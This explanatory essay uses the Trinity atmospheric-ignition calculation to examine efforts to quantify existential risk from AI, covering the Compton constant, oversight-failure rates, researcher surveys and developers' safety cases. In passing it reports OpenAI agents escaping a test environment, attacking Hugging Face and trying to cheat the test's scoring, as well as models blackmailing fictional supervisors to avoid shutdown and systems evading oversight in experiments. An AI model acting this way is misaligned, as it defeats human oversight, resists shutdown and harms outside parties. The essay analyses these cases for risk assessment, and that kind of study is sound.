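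Some skeptics reject the debate over numbers altogether. Philip Ball, who wrote in Nautilus about Oppenheimer's trip to Michigan, argues in an October 2026 essay that the story of AI destroying humanity comes from the AI industry itself (Ball, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*). He says journalists have mostly assumed that the people who build the technology must know best, and he wants more attention to where the claims come from and how the industry has framed them.

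The ignition episode gives Ball some support, since Teller, who raised the alarm, was an insider with a project to promote, and he was wrong. But the men who refuted him were insiders too, and Bethe was helping to build the same bomb. Nobody in 1942 could have worked out whether nitrogen could burn by knowing who had an interest in the answer. The group caught Teller's mistake because several people could redo the calculation, and some of them didn't share his enthusiasm for the hydrogen bomb. This is a good reason to want people outside the AI companies to have the knowledge and access to check insiders' claims, whether alarming or reassuring.

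### The uses side by side

Advocates who admire the physicists and skeptics who ask for a calculation tell nearly the same history, but they disagree about who has to prove what. Advocates who call Trinity a gamble make the decision look reckless by leaving out that the theorists had an answer before the test. Skeptics who call the fear a false alarm omit the same fact, which makes the physicists look foolish.

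| Use of the episode | What it counts | Viewpoint | Lesson for AI | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocates: the physicists checked first | Procedure | Before the test | Developers should show that a system is safe before they take the dangerous step | Wartime papers showing that the theorists had no sound answer by July 1945, or that the project would have ignored a bad one |
| Advocates: the physicists gambled | Procedure | Before the test | People in a race will accept risks on everyone's behalf | A sound worst-case calculation dated before the test, such as the missing 1943 report might contain |
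| Skeptics: the fear was a false alarm | Outcome | After the test | Discount experts' fears of extinction | A fair list of alarms, including those that people confirmed in time, on which experts were often right |
| Skeptics: the physicists did the physics | Procedure | Before the test | People who raise an alarm should produce evidence that others can check | Evidence that the physicists required proof of safety and did not wait for proof of danger, as Compton's memoir indicates |

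## Can anyone make a comparable calculation for AI?

No one has yet made a calculation for AI comparable to Konopinski, Marvin and Teller's calculation of atmospheric ignition, though both advocates and skeptics have asked for one. Engels and colleagues have made the most direct attempt. They name the unknown probability and give a formula for what follows from it, but they don't give it a value.

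### The Compton constant

The Compton constant, written p, is the probability that an AI system more capable than people escapes their control. Engels and colleagues define it for an arrangement in which developers use a trusted weak AI system to supervise a stronger one. If that goes well, the stronger system supervises a still stronger one, and so on up to superintelligence. The constant is the probability that one run of this process fails.

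One reason people want a number for AI risk is that other dangerous industries have them. American regulators want the fatality rate of aircraft below one in 100,000 per hour, and the chance of reactor core damage below one in 10,000 per year.

One successful climb doesn't end the danger, because developers keep building new systems. If people keep control through one round with probability 1 − p, they keep it through two rounds with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and through n rounds with probability

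(1 − p)ⁿ

This assumes that every round carries the same risk, that the rounds are independent, and that a single failure is permanent. Engels and colleagues also calculate a half-life, the time after which the chance of still being in control has fallen to one half:

| Chance of losing control in each round | Rounds until the chance of keeping control is one half |
|---|---|
| 3 in a million | about 231,000 |
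| 1 in 1,000 | about 690 |
| 1 in 100 | 69 |
| 1 in 10 | between 6 and 7 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 |

With a 10 percent risk per round and one round a year, the half-life is under seven years. So how often people take the risk matters as well as how large it is, and Engels and colleagues think policy and good design might greatly reduce the frequency.

The formula assumes that the risk in each round is independent, as with rolls of dice, which is only partly true of AI. Suppose the 10 percent stands for doubt about whether a method of oversight works at all. If it works, it works every time, and the chance of keeping control is still 90 percent after a hundred rounds. The risk of igniting the atmosphere was like this. Governments have set off more than 2,000 nuclear explosions, and at three in a million each, independent risks would have added up to about 0.6 percent, but they didn't add up because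 the same physics governed every explosion. AI probably falls between these two cases, because each new system is more capable than the last and a method that held for one may fail for the next.

### Tegmark's 90 percent

According to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), Tegmark said he had done calculations like Compton's and found a 90 percent probability that highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat.

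Tegmark and his co-authors give no such figure in their paper. They report that in four simplified settings, at one assumed gap in capability, oversight failed in roughly 48 to 91 percent of cases. The top of that range, 90.6 percent, is the paper's closest figure to Tegmark's number and may be its source, or he may have been giving his own judgment, with the paper as support.

Either way, 90.6 percent is the failure rate in the worst of the four settings, not the probability of a catastrophe. The rate generally falls when the gap is smaller. The researchers told the AI systems to evade oversight, so the result doesn't show how often a real system would try, whether people could recover control afterwards, or whether anyone would die. Engels and colleagues write that their framework would estimate p only if someone applied it to more realistic settings.

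Tegmark's demand that companies calculate the risk doesn't depend on his own estimate. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'", he told the newspaper, and he thought that a figure calculated by several companies would create the political will for global safety rules. That would depend on the companies agreeing on a method.

### What the bomb physicists had

The physicists were assessing a single event with a known mechanism. They trusted the relevant physical laws, could put an upper limit on the worst case, and reached an answer that skeptical colleagues could check.

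The Trinity physicists knew how the air would burn if it ignited, and could list the main ways two nitrogen nuclei might react and the energy each reaction released. People who fear AI describe many routes to catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies today's AI, mentions manipulation, engineered viruses, cyberattacks and "countless other ways", according to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). In *Which Future?* (2026), Nielsen worries most that superintelligence will discover cheap, simple technologies that could end humanity. He treats an AI that turns on people as a special case of that danger.

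Skeptics argue against the routes one at a time. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology, compares automated virus-making to building with Legos without instructions, where one misplaced piece makes the whole thing collapse. This is a good objection to one route, but it can't settle the matter as the energy-loss argument did for nitrogen, because a superintelligent system could choose among routes and look for new ones. LA-602 mentions "some other less simple mode of burning" only briefly, on its last page, but for AI, the routes no one has listed are most of the problem.

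Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told Scripps News that scientific claims must be falsifiable or they resemble religious arguments. Some steps in the feared sequence can be tested, and one has already happened. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 of some 1,200 agents joined in, mainly to find out how the test was scored and how to cheat it, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. So current systems can escape environments that their makers thought were isolated, but the incident provides little evidence about whether any system would go on to seize power.

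AI also has no equivalent of the theory of how electrons radiate. AI Impacts observes that the theory of intelligence lacks the strong foundation that nuclear physics has, and that researchers have no agreed method for calculating the risk of extinction. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, argues that we don't even have clear frameworks for thinking about what would happen if an AI system designed a better one, which then designed a better one still.

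AI researchers do have trends, and Engels and colleagues extend theirs with straight lines. The physicists could trust their formula for radiation at temperatures nobody had reached because they understood why it should hold there. Nobody has a similar reason to expect a trend in AI to continue. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes reliably forecasting technological progress as very challenging, particularly when AI is improving itself.

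The atmospheric ignition calculations could deliberately overestimate the danger and still be useful because there is a physical limit on the reaction rate: nuclei can't react much more often than they collide. No one knows of a similar limit on how persuasive or inventive a machine could be. Someone who assumes the worst about AI at every step will therefore conclude that disaster is certain, whatever the actual risk.

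Some safety researchers use the method in a limited way in work they call AI control. They assume that a system is trying to defeat its safeguards, then test whether the safeguards would stop it. They assume the worst about the system's intentions, which nobody can measure, and take its abilities from experiments. This is close to the approach of LA-602. But a test shows only the abilities that the testers managed to bring out, and its result does not carry over to a more capable system. Similarly, as bombs grew, the claim that no bomb could heat enough air to ignite the atmosphere became weaker.

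Trinity was also a single event. The atmosphere was in no danger before the detonation, and the outcome would have been clear soon afterwards. People might lose control of an AI system during training, while a company was using it internally, or after its release, and there may be no identifiable moment when it happens. In the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), David Krueger, who runs a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, describes a gradual process in which "we are handing over more and more power" to AI as it automates the economy.

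Whether the nitrogen in the air would burn also didn't depend on how careful the physicists were. But the risk from AI depends on how people build and use it, so "constant" is an odd name for p.

Bethe could check Teller's work and show him where it went wrong. A skeptic can check how Engels and colleagues reached their failure rates, but has no way to check how the results carry over from the settings they studied to the real world. Nielsen notes that people with certain kinds of expertise find it plausible that nature contains cheap ways to end civilization, while others do not, and that a few examples rarely change anyone's mind.

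### Studying weaker systems first

AI researchers have one great advantage over the bomb physicists: they can study weaker systems before they build stronger ones. The physicists would have learned almost nothing from burning a small pocket of air, but weak AI systems can misbehave in ways that people survive and record. According to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), models have violated their instructions in tests and, in simulations, have reportedly tried to blackmail fictional supervisors to avoid being shut down.

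People disagree about whether lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that the goals developers specify in training will no longer be the ones that matter once a system can rewrite itself. The evidence is also limited, because researchers catch weak systems that try to deceive them and so learn only about unsuccessful deception. Optimists reply that each generation differs only a little from the one before, so engineers can correct their methods as they go.

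The theory behind the Compton constant makes this dispute more precise. Engels and colleagues rate AI systems on the Elo scale from chess, on which a player 400 points behind wins about one game in eleven. Suppose the final system is 400 points more capable than the first supervisor, and that skill at supervising and at evading supervision each rise by one point for each point of capability.

If neither task is easier than the other, a single step of oversight succeeds about 9 percent of the time. Dividing the climb into two steps of 200 points raises the success rate of each step to 24 percent. But both steps have to succeed:

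0.24 × 0.24 ≈ 0.06

Going gradually has made things worse. Now suppose that supervising is so much easier than evading that a supervisor has an even chance against a system 400 points above it. One step then succeeds half the time. In two steps, each succeeds 76 percent of the time:

0.76 × 0.76 ≈ 0.58

Small steps therefore help only if supervising is much easier than evading supervision. Researchers can measure that difference in today's systems, but they have to assume it stays the same in much stronger ones, and that assumption is disputed.

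### Many meanings of 10 percent

Without a calculation, people ask experts. AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The median estimate of the chance of the worst outcomes was 10 percent, up from 5 percent in 2023, and the mean was 18.3 percent, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article on the survey. Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more, and 26 percent put it at 25 percent or more.

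The survey has weaknesses. AI Impacts invited nearly 20,000 researchers and about one in ten replied. The survey's authors think staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, refused to take part in an earlier round because he thought many questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the researcher who led the surveys replies that misunderstandings have made the method look less robust than it is.

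Wording makes a large difference. The researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when they estimated when every occupation could be automated, the date was 2098. Wording also affects answers about risk. In a different survey, which asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern, according to Portfolio. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, which seems to describe the same survey, calls researchers' worries more "plural, immediate, and socially-grounded" than talk of extinction suggests. Both results can be right, because a person can give extinction a 10 percent chance and still worry more about deepfakes.

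Estimates also depend on who is asked. The audience at a public event at Harvard gave a median of around 50 percent on nearly the same question, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes part of the gap to self-selection. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) surveyed 241 AI models. Their agreement with the researchers' median adds little evidence, because they were trained on text that people wrote, including text about such surveys.

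The figure of 10 percent now appears in several estimates that refer to different events:

| Who | Estimate | Of what | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Median of 10% | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Above 10% | Extinction | Within ten years |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | AI kills all humans | Within ten years |
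| More than 270 experts on AI risk | 10% | Over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, without more safeguards | Within five years |
| 103 AI researchers, October 2026 | More than four in ten gave at least 10% | A catastrophe caused by AI | This century |

The fourth estimate comes from NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*. The last comes from the newest survey, as reported in Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. A loss of $100 billion would be a disaster for many people, but it is about the cost of a bad hurricane and doesn't belong in the same calculation as extinction.

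Speakers and headline writers conflate these events. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told TVW that the median researcher sees about a 10 percent chance that AI "kills us all", although some of the researchers had permanent disempowerment in mind. A Los Angeles Times summary described Hubinger's estimate as a risk "this decade", but he had written about the next ten years. Hinton, whose estimate is among the most quoted, told the BBC in the same interview that "Nobody knows how to estimate it".

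Fewer people say how much risk they would accept. Scott Aaronson's limit, 2 percent in exchange for an enormous benefit, is a fifth of the survey's median. Compton's limit of three in a million, if he said it, is about 1/33,000 of the median.

A developer who accepts the median and keeps building AI needs a different argument, usually that someone else would build it anyway. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more and calls that absurdly high. He says he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk. SMARTmania reports that Geoffrey Irving, who puts the chance at about half, thinks companies exaggerate how much this is a coordination problem and could simply stop on their own.

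### Are the numbers any use for policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. They ask how anyone could justify such an estimate to people who don't already believe it. Insurers can count past accidents, and astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid impact from physics and observations of the sky. For extinction by AI, they argue, there are no comparable past cases and no theory that yields a number, so only the forecaster's judgment is left. They conclude that governments owe people a better reason than that before restricting what they do.

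Narayanan and Kapoor don't think skilled forecasters solve the problem, because a good record on ordinary questions reveals little about skill with very rare events. Suppose someone gives a 1 percent chance to each of 100 unrelated disasters, and none of them happens. If every forecast was right, the chance of that result is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

The result is therefore compatible with both the forecasts and the view that the disasters were practically impossible. About 300 such questions would all have to pass without a disaster before the forecaster began to look clearly too pessimistic.

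This is a strong argument against treating 10 percent as a measurement. But a government that lets development continue is also acting on a view of the risk, and that view has no better support than the estimates it rejects. A very strict limit can be applied without a precise estimate. Even if nobody can say whether the risk is 10 percent or one in 10,000, both figures are far above three in a million. Under the rule in Compton's memoir, not knowing the risk would itself be a reason to wait.

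Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that such a rule would block any technology for which someone can imagine a disaster. The physicists avoided this problem because they had a specific mechanism to check, but there is no agreed mechanism for AI. The two positions are closer in practice than they seem, since Narayanan and Kapoor favor policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates. Outside testing of powerful systems, for example, is worth having whether the risk is large or small.

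To build a record that people can check, the Forecasting Research Institute asks specialists, experienced forecasters and the public for specific predictions about AI and measures their accuracy over time, according to Insider.gr's *Θα πεθάνουμε όλοι από την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη;*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article. One question in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* is whether more of the largest democracies will slide into authoritarianism by 2040. The answers could show whether people with high estimates of extinction risk are usually wrong about nearer events, though they can't confirm a forecast of extinction.

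### What developers do instead

AI developers mostly write arguments instead of calculating probabilities. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have written safety cases for decades. LA-602 is close to a safety case for an atomic bomb, since it makes a claim, supports it with several lines of argument, and identifies where the evidence is weak.

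In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce safety cases before frontier training runs, which create the most capable new models, can continue. This would put the burden of proof on the people building the system, as Compton did in his memoir. It would also apply before release, which matters if a system could do harm while still inside the company. But someone has to judge whether the safety case is good enough. A company that has already spent a great deal of money on a run would also find it harder to stop, as the Manhattan Project would have by 1945.

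Anthropic rates the danger in words. In a 2025 report on its model Claude Opus 4, it judged the risk of sabotage by the model "very low, but not completely negligible". It uses similar terms for the risk from misalignment in its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. It also issued broader risk reports in February and August 2026. The version of the August report that *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites is redacted, so outsiders can't check all of its reasoning.

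"Very low" could mean one in a thousand or one in a million, and the difference matters if the risk recurs. Suppose it means one in a thousand for each model, and developers release a hundred such models over the next decade. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

That is close to Hubinger's estimate for the same period. So Anthropic can rate each of its models as very low risk while Hubinger, who leads one of its safety research teams, puts the chance of extinction above 10 percent, and both could be right. He was also thinking of future systems much more capable than those in the reports.

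Outside evaluators now do some checking of AI systems, whereas nobody outside the Manhattan Project checked the ignition calculations before Trinity. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI invited METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research, a safety group, to investigate. In September 2026, Amodei called for independent evaluators to assess companies' models. In the United States, developers can let intelligence agencies examine frontier models before release, according to TVW, but no law requires it across the industry.

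The METR and Redwood investigation was useful because the investigators could reconstruct what the agents had done. But they were examining an attack that had already happened, at the invitation of the company responsible. A safety case for the next training run would have to show what a system that doesn't exist yet will be unable to do, or why its safeguards would stop it if it tried.
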